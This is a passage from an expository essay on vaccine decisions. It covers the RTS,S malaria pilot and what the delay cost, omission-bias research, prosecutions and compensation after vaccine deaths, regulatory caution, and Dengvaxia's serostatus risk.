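Agyapong, Akite and colleagues (2021) found in *Baseline incidence of meningitis, malaria, mortality and other health outcomes* that malaria killed about 231 of every 100,000 young children a year in parts of Ghana and Kenya before the vaccine arrived. If RTS,S prevented 32% of such deaths for four years, it would save about 3,000 girls per million. If the signal was real, the vaccine would cause a net 11,000 deaths per million. By this rough calculation, vaccinating girls was the better choice only if the signal had less than about a one in five chance of being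 real. The threshold was probably lower, because malaria kills fewer children as they grow older. Investigators thought the signal was probably false, but few could have confidently put its chance of being real below one in ten. Better information could therefore have changed the decision, and only a much larger study could provide it.

### How the pilot worked

The pilot covered 158 areas, with 66 in Ghana and 46 each in Kenya and Malawi. Each area had about 100,000 inhabitants and 4,000 births a year. Health officials chose half of the areas at random to introduce the vaccine in 2019, while the other half waited. Vaccination began in Malawi on 23 April, Ghana on 30 April and Kenya on 13 September. A network of 26,000 local reporters recorded children's deaths, and 18 hospitals tested for meningitis and severe malaria.

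Comparing the areas directly would have been misleading if one half had better hospitals or more complete records. The researchers therefore also counted events among children who were too young or too old for the vaccine, and calculated

*Rate ratio* = (eligible ÷ ineligible cases in vaccinating areas) ÷ (eligible ÷ ineligible cases in comparison areas)

A ratio of 1 means that the vaccine made no difference. If a hospital misses a third of meningitis cases at every age, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a third, so the ratio stays the same.

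Many eligible children in the pilot missed doses, and a few in the comparison areas got them, so any harm would look smaller than in the trial. Milligan and Fogelson (2024), in *Statistical report, RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine Pilot Evaluation (MVPE)*, calculate that the trial's tenfold increase in meningitis would have shown up as about a fourfold increase. The team planned for a 90% chance of detecting each signal if it was as large as in the trial. They also wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 10% fall in child deaths in each country, but fewer children died than expected, so they had to combine data from the three countries.

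In 2019, WHO's advisers agreed that WHO could recommend the vaccine for general use once the safety signals were resolved and the data on severe malaria and deaths were consistent with a benefit. They expected enough data on the signals after about 24 months and the full analysis of deaths after 46.

### What the pilot found

By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose. WHO reviewed the results that summer and recommended the vaccine on 6 October 2021 for children in areas with moderate or high malaria transmission. Asante, Mathanga and colleagues published the 24-month figures in 2024 in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, and Milligan and Fogelson reported on the full 46 months the same year. The table gives rate ratios with their 95% ranges. For deaths, it compares the vaccine's effect on girls with its effect on boys, so a ratio above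 1 means the effect was worse for girls.

| Signal | In the trial | Expected in the pilot if real | Found after 24 months | Found after 46 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 10.5 | 4.09 | 0.63 (0.22–1.79) | 0.98 (0.63–1.52) |
| Cerebral malaria | 2.15 | 1.62 | 1.03 (0.61–1.74) | 0.94 (0.63–1.39) |
| Deaths, girls relative to boys | 2.61 | 1.87 | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) | 1.04 (0.93–1.15) |

The pilot's results for meningitis and girls' deaths are clearly inconsistent with the trial's signals, but its results for cerebral malaria are less conclusive. The trial's estimate was so imprecise that the true increase could have been as small as 10%, and the pilot could not rule out an increase that small. Milligan and Fogelson write that they found no evidence of an increase but could not exclude the original signal. This uncertainty matters less when comparing expected deaths, because the count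 of deaths from all causes already includes any additional deaths from cerebral malaria.

That count favours the vaccine. After 24 months, deaths other than from injury had fallen by 9% among children old enough for three doses, with a range from no change to an 18% fall, and hospital admissions for severe malaria had fallen by 32%. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*, the vaccinating areas had 5,576 deaths among eligible children and 7,534 among ineligible children, while the comparison areas had 6,152 and 7,044. That is 0.74 deaths among eligible children for each death among ineligible children in the vaccinating areas and 0.87 in the comparison areas, a ratio of 0.85. Weighting the three countries by the precision of their data raises the ratio to 0.87, a 13% reduction in deaths,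 with a range from 3% to 23%.

Deaths among eligible children were only 9% lower in the vaccinating areas, and the rest of the reduction comes from adjusting for the higher number of deaths there among ineligible children. The adjustment is reasonable, since the vaccine could not have affected children who never qualified for it, but the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction.

The benefit also faded. Admissions for severe malaria fell by 40% in roughly the first six months after the third dose, by 20% over the next eight months or so, by 16% in the year after the fourth dose was due, and not measurably after that. In that last period, when the children were oldest, deaths were no higher than in the comparison areas. This is some reassurance about the theory of delayed immunity, but the estimate ranges from 21% fewer deaths to 26% more.

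A separate study that GSK funded points the same way but adds little precision. In *Safety of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, Haine, Oneko and colleagues (2025) followed 44,912 children until a year after the third dose. They found one confirmed case of meningitis in each group, and three cases of cerebral malaria among vaccinated children against two among unvaccinated children. With so few cases, the vaccine could have done anything from cutting the risk of cerebral malaria by three-quarters to multiplying it by eight. The death rate was 660 per 100,000 per year in vaccinated children and 725 in unvaccinated children, a difference that chance could explain. The rate was similar for boys and girls.

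### What the wait cost

The firmest estimate of deaths from withholding RTS,S covers the pilot's comparison areas. If the vaccine would have prevented 13% of the 6,152 deaths there, withholding it led to about 800 deaths, with a range from about 200 to 1,400.

Without the vaccine, about 7,250 of a million eligible children would die in a year, at the death rate Haine and colleagues found in unvaccinated children. The pilot reduced deaths by 13% when 71% of children had received three doses, and the reduction lasted about two years, so a wider rollout to these million children would prevent about 1,900 deaths. At the pilot's coverage, this would take about 2.7 million doses, or 1,400 for each death prevented. This estimate is optimistic because children die less often as they grow older. The news site Medical Brief, however, reports that the vaccine prevented 993 deaths over 46 months of the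 pilot, when clinics in the vaccinating areas gave 3.95 million doses, or about 4,000 for each death prevented. This figure understates the benefit because many children had only recently been vaccinated when the count ended.

The number of deaths an earlier rollout could have prevented therefore depends mostly on how many doses it could have delivered. If it had delivered 10 million a year from January 2016, about ten times what the pilot used, it would have added about 55 million doses to the pilot's by October 2021 and prevented roughly 14,000 to 39,000 more deaths. If it had started in April 2019 instead, it would have prevented about 6,000 to 16,000 more.

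Without limits on doses and money, vaccinating earlier would have saved far more children. General use would have saved about 52,000 a year once every age group had been vaccinated, assuming that half of the 475,000 child deaths from malaria in 2021 were at ages the vaccine protects and that it prevented 22% of them, matching the fall in severe malaria over the whole pilot. Ten million doses a year would have saved between 5% and 14% as many.

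Asante and colleagues reported forecasts, made after the recommendation, that supply would remain far below demand for another four to six years. The delay probably caused part of the shortage, since manufacturers seldom build factories for a product that nobody has recommended. But where doses are scarce, some areas have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random causes no extra deaths overall. Leaving the comparison areas unvaccinated caused about 800 additional child deaths only if there were enough doses and staff to vaccinate those areas too.

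Money was the other limit. Devex's *Is the first malaria vaccine worth the cost* puts the price of the four doses at €37.20, which would have made RTS,S the most expensive vaccine that Gavi asks countries to help pay for. In Nigeria, where about a third of all malaria deaths occur, the government spends about $10 per person a year on health, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. At €9.30 a dose, the estimates above imply that preventing a death costs €13,000 to €37,000 in vaccine alone. An earlier model in *Modelled public health impact and cost effectiveness* (2021) had found RTS,S good value, at $87 per year of healthy life saved, but it assumed $5 a dose. Some of the money for an earlier rollout might have saved more children if spent on something else, such as mosquito nets.

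Since 2021, funding seems to have mattered at least as much as permission. A second vaccine, R21, is cheaper, and the Center for Global Development estimates that it costs $4,200 per life saved. By 2026, 25 African countries were vaccinating children against malaria. Kate O'Brien, who directs WHO's immunisation department, said that year that supply was sufficient but countries needed more money to buy enough vaccine.

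### Critics on both sides

Some researchers thought WHO had been too permissive. Doshi (2020), in *WHO’s malaria vaccine study represents a “serious breach of international ethical standards”*, reported that clinics did not tell parents their children were part of a study. WHO called the project a "pilot introduction" rather than research, and assumed that parents who brought a child for vaccination after general publicity had consented. Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, replied that "implied consent is no consent at all". Kimmelman, who doubts worst-case reasoning in a health crisis, noted that WHO had registered the pilot as a study in a public clinical trials database. *WHO Malaria Vaccine ‘Rollout’ In Africa Raises Ethical Questions* (Clinical Research News, 2020) reported that members of the committee that wrote the international ethics guidelines WHO says it follows also sided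 with the critics.

WHO's defence was that national health ministries were giving the vaccine in routine clinics, where parents don't sign consent forms but can refuse. The researchers did seek consent for collecting most data, though not for the vaccination itself. If the ministries had given RTS,S to everyone, they would have needed no more consent from parents and would have learned much less. But WHO ran the pilot because it did not yet know whether the vaccine was safe enough for general use, and most parents would want to know about that uncertainty before agreeing.

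WHO's handling of the girls' deaths is harder to defend than the missing forms. Its training material for the pilot countries mentioned meningitis and cerebral malaria but left out the higher death rate among girls, because WHO thought the evidence too weak to call it even a potential risk. Anders Björkman, a malaria researcher at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, objected that it was a potential risk whether or not it turned out to be real. He was right on the evidence available in 2020. Deaths among girls were one of the main outcomes WHO had set up the pilot to measure, and telling parents would have done little harm beyond leading some to refuse the vaccine.

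Björkman had also joined the Danish researchers Aaby, Fisker and Benn in arguing, in *WHO’s rollout of malaria vaccine in Africa*, that WHO should judge the vaccine by overall deaths and wait four to five years before deciding. After the 2021 recommendation, *RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2023) criticized WHO for acting on two years of data, using severe malaria as a stand-in for deaths, and not ruling out higher mortality in vaccinated girls. The critics predicted that early results would overstate the vaccine's benefit. This was true for severe malaria, where the reduction shrank from 32% to 22%, but the reduction in deaths grew from 9% to 13%, and the benefit was about the same for girls and boys.

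WHO's decision was also sound given what it knew in 2021. The range for girls' deaths relative to boys' went no higher than 1.21, far below the 1.87 expected if the signal was real, and every main measure of benefit favoured the vaccine. Waiting for the other two years of data would have delayed protection for children in many more countries and probably would not have changed the recommendation.

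Those who think the process was too slow have a stronger case about the years before the pilot. WHO recommended the pilot in January 2016, its ethics committee approved the protocol in February 2018, and the first child in Malawi received a dose in April 2019. Researchers used some of those 39 months to measure background rates, but they couldn't learn whether the signals were real until children in the pilot areas were vaccinated. WHO based its decision on evidence gathered over the next 30 months. Starting earlier would have produced the same evidence and protected the pilot's children sooner.

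The Center for Global Development also criticizes the slow rollout since the recommendation. It estimates that under Gavi's current plans, it will take another decade for every child in the affected countries to have access to a malaria vaccine, even though R21 is available in almost unlimited supply.

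## Why deaths from acting are blamed more than deaths from waiting

About 800 of the 6,152 children who died in the malaria pilot's comparison areas would probably have lived if clinics there had offered the vaccine, but nobody can identify them. When someone dies of VITT, doctors can usually trace the death to a particular injection, because the condition is almost unknown in unvaccinated people.

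Deaths from acting attract more blame partly because they are often easier to trace to a decision. Many people also judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, even when they know exactly who died and why. Psychologists call this omission bias and have often studied it by asking people about imaginary vaccines.

### The highest vaccine risk people accept

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 20 people to imagine a flu epidemic among young children. One child in ten would catch the flu and one in 100 of those would die, so the flu would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely but might itself kill some recipients. Participants marked every vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old, and every rate at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

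Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate up to 9 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5 when participants decided for their own child and 5.8 when they decided on the law. Baron and Ritov (1994) report in *Reference points and omission bias* that the reluctant participants accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, half the risk from the flu, and that some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

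The researchers then varied the story. The table gives the average highest vaccine death rate that participants accepted, per 10,000 children.

| Version of the story | Own child | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only 100 children in 10,000 are susceptible to the side effect, and no test can identify them | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, but the susceptible children have too much of a certain chemical in their bodies | 3.2 | 3.1 |
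| The vaccine kills nobody but sometimes fails, so that some vaccinated children die of flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

In the second and third versions, a child's overall chance of dying is the same as in the basic case for any given death rate. Knowing that a susceptible group exists doesn't help a parent who can't find out whether their child belongs to it. Even so, 12 of the 20 participants accepted less risk in the second version than in the first, and two accepted more. Ritov and Baron suspected that some people hoped to get the test somehow, so they told another 22 people that the test worked only at birth and it was too late to test their child. Eight of them still accepted less risk, and one accepted more.

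Their explanation is that people who notice missing information hold off until they have it, a good habit when the information is obtainable. VITT resembles the third version because only carriers of certain antibody genes seem to be susceptible, and clinics in 2021 could not identify them. Regulators could at least hope to learn more by waiting, but participants in the experiment could not.

In the last version, the vaccine causes no deaths, so reluctance to kill a child can't affect the answer. Participants still stopped at about 7 when they should have gone up to 9. Roughly half of the shortfall in the basic case must therefore come from something else, such as a feeling that a vaccine should bring a large improvement to be worth the trouble.

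Taken at face value, the answers in the basic case mean that a death from the vaccine counts about 1.8 times as much as a death from flu (10 divided by 5.5). Compared with the version in which the vaccine merely fails, it counts about 1.3 times as much (7.1 divided by 5.5). Neither weight would have changed the verdict for English people in their late fifties in March 2021, because that would have taken a weight of at least five. For Italians aged 18 to 24, the vaccine prevented an estimated 1.48 deaths for each one it caused, so only the weight of 1.8 would reverse the verdict.

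An average bias of this size matters only when the expected deaths from vaccinating and from waiting are close. It can't explain why governments suspended the vaccine for older people, although a minority who accept no vaccine risk would object to vaccination at any age.

### Bias, method or regret

People may choose differently in real life than in imaginary cases, so Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, wrote to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. These parents were more likely to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice, which would explain their refusal without any bias. But they were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers allowed for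 their beliefs about the danger. The survey can't show whether the bias came before the refusal, because parents who had already refused the vaccine may have picked answers that fitted their decision. The magazine's readers are also an unusual group, and nearly half of those contacted did not reply.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubted that people generally have this bias. When the vaccine and the disease were equally dangerous, clear majorities of both the 103 students and the 192 other adults they asked chose to vaccinate. In further experiments, they found problems with the questions used in earlier studies that could make people look more reluctant to vaccinate than they were.

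Ritov and Baron's own figures partly support this complaint. In another experiment, they reversed the question, telling 40 people how many children the vaccine would kill and asking how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. For a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584 flu deaths, about 260 times as many. For a vaccine that killed 1,000, it was about 11 times as many. A few extreme answers probably inflated these averages. Still, the method can't be precise if vaccine deaths count less than twice as much as flu deaths under one wording and about 260 times as much under another.

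Connolly and Reb thought that people chose whatever they expected to regret least. Some imagined feeling worse if a vaccinated child died of a side effect, and others if an unvaccinated child died of the disease. The same motive therefore led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. When asked to explain their choices, few mentioned acting or not acting. Ritov and Baron had already objected that the decision-maker's regret is a poor justification because it is the child who may die.

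Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new experiments that still showed omission bias. They conceded that some people instead prefer to act. They thought the bias depended largely on whether a choice causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether it is an action. They considered the bias a concern even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

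By this stage both sides accepted that people differ a great deal and that many are willing to vaccinate, so they disagreed less than it might seem. It remains unclear how large the reluctant group is. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their participants showed no bias, but in 1994 they described most answers in one experiment as well below 9. For a vaccination programme, the size of a reluctant minority can matter more than the majority's view, because measles can spread once more than about 5% of people are unprotected.

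Later research tested this difference in simpler cases than vaccination. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a well-known 1991 experiment, this time with 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Participants in the original experiment compared both endings, which may have prompted them to look for a difference, whereas each participant in the new one read only one ending. Those who read that he recommended the dressing still rated his conduct as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held him more responsible.

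Unexpectedly, participants thought the player would feel more regret if he had kept quiet than if he had recommended the dressing, whereas older research usually finds more regret after acting. But the player is a cheat, and participants who thought his behaviour more deliberate also expected him to feel less regret. His case is therefore a poor guide to how a well-meaning parent or health minister would feel.

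A meta-analysis published in 2022 pooled 21 samples from 13 articles on omission bias. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. An effect of that size means the typical judgement of a harmful act is harsher than about two-thirds of judgements of an equivalent omission. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, had mixed results, but the effect remained after most of the corrections.

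The effect was stronger for moral judgements and blame than for decisions. If that holds outside the laboratory, a person might choose a vaccine for their own child and still condemn an official whose vaccine killed a neighbour's child. Officials who expect such blame have a reason to be more cautious than members of the public would be for themselves. Parents also seem to expect blame. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* links omission bias in parents to a stronger expectation of being to blame for side effects, and finds that parents with a stronger bias give vaccination a lower priority.

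### What investigators can trace

Investigators can link a death to a decision when the illness would otherwise have been rare, which has little to do with anyone's psychology. Germany had seven brain clots when about one was expected, so the vaccine caused roughly six of them, and the chance that it caused any one patient's clot was about 86%. The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere.

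| Cases | Total | Due to the decision | Chance for any one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| German brain clots, March 2021 | 7 | about 6 | 86% |
| Ordinary clots, if the vaccine had added 6 to an expected 110 | 116 | 6 | 5% |
| Child deaths in the malaria pilot's comparison areas | 6,152 | about 800 | 13% |

Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all seven German patients would meet that test, although one of their cases was probably a coincidence. About 800 of the 6,152 families lost a child who would otherwise have lived, but none of the families would meet the test.

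The middle row concerns an act, but nobody could have identified its victims. The same would have been true if RTS,S really had raised girls' death rates. Victims of an omission can also be identifiable, like the American girl who missed her birth dose and caught hepatitis B after a hospital misread her mother's test result.

Known vaccine deaths can usually be traced to the vaccine, because safety monitoring works best on illnesses that are otherwise rare. But deaths caused by a pause in vaccination look like other deaths from the disease.

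Being able to trace a death to a decision also strengthens the psychological effect. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) found that people accepted less risk from a vaccine when the decision-maker would learn how the choice had turned out. If a child dies hours after an injection, the parent, the doctor, the manufacturer and the minister will all learn of it at once.

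### Prosecutors and the two kinds of death

Italian prosecutors have investigated both deaths from acting and deaths from waiting. In March 2021, navy officer Stefano Paternò died in Sicily within about a day of receiving the AstraZeneca vaccine. According to The Japan Times (2021), a prosecutor in Syracuse put two doctors and a nurse under investigation for possible manslaughter on 11 March and ordered the seizure of tens of thousands of doses from the same batch nationwide. He called the seizure a precaution, but health workers were angry and thought it unnecessary. ANSA's *AstraZeneca CEO probed in sailor's death* (2021) reports that the head of the company's Italian branch was also under investigation, as a formality.

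A few days later, prosecutors in Piedmont seized another 393,600 doses after Sandro Tognatti, a 57-year-old music teacher, died hours after his injection (DispatchLIVE's *Italy prosecutors seize batch of AstraZeneca vaccine after death of man* (2021)). At the early estimates of 4 to 8 VITT deaths per million, using the whole batch would have caused about two or three deaths. Each week of delay would have led to about four more deaths from COVID-19 if the doses were meant for people of Tognatti's age, those people faced that month's English death rate, and clinics could not replace the doses. The relatives of those four people would have had no reason to link the deaths to the seizure.

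The strongest Italian case is that of Camilla Canepa, an 18-year-old student who died in June 2021 after receiving the AstraZeneca vaccine at a public vaccination day. ANSA's *5 probed after girl 18 died after covid jab* (2024) reports that she had no earlier illness and that the autopsy attributed her fatal clots to the vaccine. For her age group, the Italian estimates left it unclear whether the vaccine prevented more deaths than it caused. Prosecutors investigated five doctors, and a judge in Genoa cleared them all in April 2025. Zambrano's bitter commentary on the ruling, *Il vaccino ha ucciso, ma nessuno ha "sparato"* (2025), points out that the judge did not deny that the vaccine had killed her.

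In the opposite kind of case, prosecutors in Bergamo accused Giuseppe Conte, the former prime minister, and Roberto Speranza, the former health minister, of causing deaths in early 2020 by failing to extend a local lockdown to the nearby towns of Alzano Lombardo and Nembro. They alleged 4,148 excess deaths and named 57 people as victims in the indictment. In June 2023 the judges dropped the case, finding no evidence that any of the 57 was among the 4,148 (ANSA, 2023). Relatives of the dead called the ruling a slap in the face.

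According to The Local's *Italy’s ex-PM and health minister cleared in Covid investigation* (2023), the judges also called the crime of negligently causing an epidemic by omission "unrealistic" in this case, partly because Speranza had followed his experts' advice. Italy's highest court, the Corte di cassazione (2025), has since ruled in a case from Sardinia that a person can commit this crime by omission. That removes one obstacle for future prosecutors, but manslaughter charges would still need named victims.

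A similar investigation in France ended in July 2025, after five years. It cleared Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, and two former health ministers, whom complainants had accused of "failing to fight disaster" (Euronews (2025)).

Authorities do face prosecution for omissions, but the Canepa, Bergamo and French cases all ended without a conviction. Cases over a death from vaccination start more easily and can reach frontline staff. Within two days of the Sicilian death, the suspects included a nurse. The omission cases took years, needed estimates for whole populations and were aimed at national politicians. They also concerned the chaotic first months of the pandemic, when thousands were dying at once. A vaccine pause causes fewer deaths, and they are harder to see. Faranda and colleagues attribute 260 deaths to a three-day interruption in Italy, a figure they calculated as the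 difference between the averages of two sets of simulations.

Italy reduced vaccinators' risk of prosecution with a decree of 1 April 2021, three weeks after the Syracuse investigation began. The law firm CMS explains in *Criminal liability from the administration of the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* that the decree ruled out criminal penalties for manslaughter or negligent injury if the vaccinator had followed the terms of the vaccine's licence and the health ministry's circulars. Families could still sue for damages. The decree did not protect a doctor who departed from the circulars because a particular patient would benefit.

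### Lawsuits and compensation

Manufacturers face the same imbalance. Ritov and Baron point out that American law made companies pay for harm from the vaccines they produced but not for harm from failing to produce one. The Sabin polio vaccine, which contains live virus, occasionally causes polio, and courts held its producer liable. The Salk vaccine, which contains killed virus, sometimes fails to prevent polio. Ritov and Baron knew of no lawsuits over such failures, although they considered the Sabin vaccine safer overall. Courts did hold one maker of the Salk vaccine, Cutter Laboratories, liable after batches containing live virus gave children polio in 1955, but that was also harm from a vaccine the company had produced.

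By 1987 only one American company, Lederle, still made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It set aside 70% of the price as a reserve against lawsuits. The estimated risk at the time was one permanent neurological injury per 310,000 doses, but later research has cast doubt on that estimate.

Liability can remove a useful product from the market. Suppose a vaccine prevents 100 deaths per million recipients and causes one, and courts award $5 million for each death it causes. Liability then adds $5 to the cost of every dose. If buyers won't pay that, the company stops production. For every million people who would have been vaccinated, 100 then die of the disease instead of one dying of the vaccine, and none of the 100 families can sue.

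In 1986 the US Congress responded with a no-fault scheme that pays people injured by routine vaccines from a tax on each dose. A special federal court hears the claims (CBS News, *Vaccine court*, 2026). The scheme still doesn't cover COVID-19 vaccines (CBS News, *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*), so people with VITT have had to apply to a separate, less generous federal programme. Dorit Reiss, an American law professor, calls for reform in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*.

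The UK pays a one-off £120,000 to people its assessors judge to be at least 60% disabled by a vaccine, or to the families of those who died. The scheme was criticised at Hallett's Covid-19 Inquiry. On 16 October 2026 the government published its reply, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), and ministers promised to overhaul the scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026).

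No-fault schemes help with the incentive problem because they pay victims without finding anyone at fault and spread the cost over everyone who benefits. They don't cover people who die while waiting, although in principle a state could compensate those families too. If each of the 6,152 families in the malaria pilot received 13% of the usual award for a death, the total would equal 800 full awards, one for each death the wait caused. Legal scholars call this proportional liability. Most of the money would go to families whom the wait had not harmed, which is hard to defend as compensation even if it gives the authority the right incentive.

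### Regulators' two kinds of error

Whenever regulators assess a new drug, they risk either approving one that turns out to be harmful, or refusing or delaying one that would have saved lives. Patients harmed by an approved drug may have a recognisable injury, while those who die waiting for a good one appear to have died of their disease.

In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Thousands of babies were born with severe limb defects in countries that had approved it, and President Kennedy gave her a well-deserved medal in 1962. But an official who approves a good drug a year early is unlikely to get a medal, since nobody knows whose lives the decision saved. Officials who act can also lose their jobs. David Sencer, the CDC director who pressed for the American swine flu vaccination programme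 of 1976, lost his post the next year, and many observers attributed this to the programme.

A delay attracts more blame when the people it harms know who they are. In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS campaigned against the FDA's slow procedures and demonstrated outside its headquarters, and the agency sped up access to experimental drugs. These patients had a diagnosis and could organise, whereas healthy people waiting for a vaccine don't know which of them will fall ill.

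The evidence on whether regulators are too cautious is mixed. The usual standard of proof allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, it was about 24% to 28%, so the FDA's standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the standard was too lax. A regulator driven only by fear of blame for bad approvals would presumably be too strict everywhere. The best standard also depends on how many candidate drugs work, and is stricter if most don't.

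A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. That estimate suggests reviews had been too slow before the law, though the cause may have been a shortage of staff rather than fear of blame. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

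### The case for blaming those who act

Blaming acts more than omissions may be useful even if it sometimes leads to worse decisions. Ritov and Baron accept that the distinction is a good rule of thumb in everyday life. People who harm others by acting usually know what they are doing and often mean it, while people who fail to help are often unaware that anyone needs help. Whether causing a death is also morally worse than failing to prevent one is a separate question.

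Punishing acts usually takes less effort too. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, give the example of litter on a beach. One person dropped it, but everyone who walked past could have picked it up, so enforcing a rule against dropping litter means punishing far fewer people than enforcing a rule against leaving it there.

They tested whether people follow this logic in a game played for real money by groups of five. In one version, one player could gain 40 units by making a victim lose 120, and two others could undo the loss by paying 40 between them. In the other version, the harm occurred only if two people acted and one refused to repair it, so punishing the omission was more efficient. The victim and a bystander, who decided on the punishments together, punished acts more than omissions in both versions. Many players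 also punished omissions, and they shifted slightly towards whichever punishment was more efficient, but this shift was much smaller than their general preference for punishing acts.

Neither of these defences fits a health authority well. When a ministry pauses a vaccine, responsibility lies with the few officials who could have decided otherwise, rather than being spread across many bystanders. They can't plead ignorance either, since estimating the deaths from a delay is part of their job.

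A better defence is that estimated benefits are easy to exaggerate. If a company or minister could answer every traceable death with an estimate of lives saved, they would be hard to hold to account, because outsiders can check the death but can't easily check the estimate. Even disinterested researchers get such estimates badly wrong, as the disputes over the Dutch side-effect reports and the French and Italian epidemic model show. Blaming manufacturers and regulators for traceable deaths gives them a reason to test thoroughly, keep watching for side effects after approval and warn patients promptly, and only they have the information to do so.

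This justifies scrutinizing acts closely, but it doesn't require us to ignore omissions. Handfield and his co-authors describe research in which people were more willing to see someone's failure to water plants as the cause of the plants' death if that person had promised to water them. A clear duty can therefore lead people to treat an omission as a cause. A law could require any authority that pauses a vaccine to publish, on the same day, the number of deaths it expects the pause to cause and the assumptions behind that number. Officials would then have to defend the estimate, and others could compare it with what happened. The comparison would usually be rough, but the malaria pilot chose at random which areas would wait, so researchers could estimate the deaths from waiting without identifying which children died because of it.

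## Is causing a death worse than failing to prevent one?

A minister could publish the deaths expected from a pause and still defend it, on the ground that killing one person is worse than letting several die. The opposing argument is that an authority should choose the course with fewer expected deaths. It has four premises:

1. The authority has to follow one of the available courses, and some people will die under each.
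2. Its job is to protect the people in its care, and every life counts equally.
3. Dying is as bad for the person who dies whether a vaccine or a disease is the cause.
4. The way a death comes about gives the authority no further reason to prefer a course with more deaths.

Most objections concern premise 4. A murder victim loses no more than a swimmer whom a bystander fails to rescue, yet almost everyone thinks the murderer has done something worse than the bystander. Someone can therefore accept that a VITT death is no worse for the victim than a COVID-19 death and still think the authority does a greater wrong by causing the first than by failing to prevent the second.

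### When everyone's own risk falls

The argument is strongest when the same people face both risks. For English people in their late fifties in March 2021, four weeks of protection would have prevented about 42 deaths per million, while early estimates suggested VITT would cause 4 to 8. As far as anyone could tell, vaccination lowered each person's chance of dying by at least 34 in a million, so each had reason to agree to it in advance for their own sake.

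The people VITT kills are mostly not the people COVID-19 would have killed, so a bereaved family can truthfully say that their relative would probably have lived without the vaccine. But nobody could have known that beforehand. Surgeons accept the same kind of risk. A general anaesthetic kills roughly one patient in 100,000, according to Pugh and colleagues, yet no one thinks a surgeon should leave a dangerous appendix in place to avoid causing a death. In a case like this, people who want the authority never to cause a death are asking it to raise everyone's risk, including their own.

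The agreement depends on what people know. Carriers of the antibody genes linked to VITT probably ran a far higher risk than average in 2021, but no clinic could identify them, so the average was the best estimate anyone could give them. The argument becomes much harder to make when a test could tell people whether they carry the genes.

### Dengvaxia

Dengvaxia, made by Sanofi Pasteur, was the first licensed dengue vaccine. Dengue virus has four types, and a person's second infection is usually the most dangerous because antibodies from the first can help a virus of another type enter cells. Later infections are seldom severe. Researchers think the vaccine acts like an infection without symptoms. It protects a child who has already had dengue, but in a child who has not, it can make the first natural infection behave like a second one.

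There were signs of this in trials before the vaccine was licensed in December 2015. Vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 had more hospital admissions in the third year, so Sanofi sought a licence only for ages 9 and over. Nobody knew whether the problem was age or the lack of an earlier infection, because researchers had taken blood before vaccination from only about 4,000 of more than 30,000 participants. *The Long-Term Safety, Public Health Impact, and Cost-Effectiveness of Routine Vaccination*, a 2016 comparison of models, predicted more admissions among never-infected recipients where dengue was less common. In its 2016 position paper, the WHO recognised the possibility and discouraged travellers from having the vaccine, according to an essay in Books & Ideas, but still recommended it in countries where dengue was widespread. It advised countries to use the vaccine preferably where about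 70% or more of the target age group had been infected, and not to use it where fewer than 50% had.

In November 2017 Sanofi announced the results of a reanalysis that used a new blood test. The test detects antibodies to a protein that natural dengue viruses have and the vaccine lacks, so researchers could use samples taken after vaccination to estimate who had been infected before it. *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018) gives the shares of children aged 9 to 16 who were hospitalized with dengue within five years.

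| Before vaccination | Vaccinated | Control | Difference per million vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously infected | 0.38% | 1.88% | 15,000 fewer admissions |
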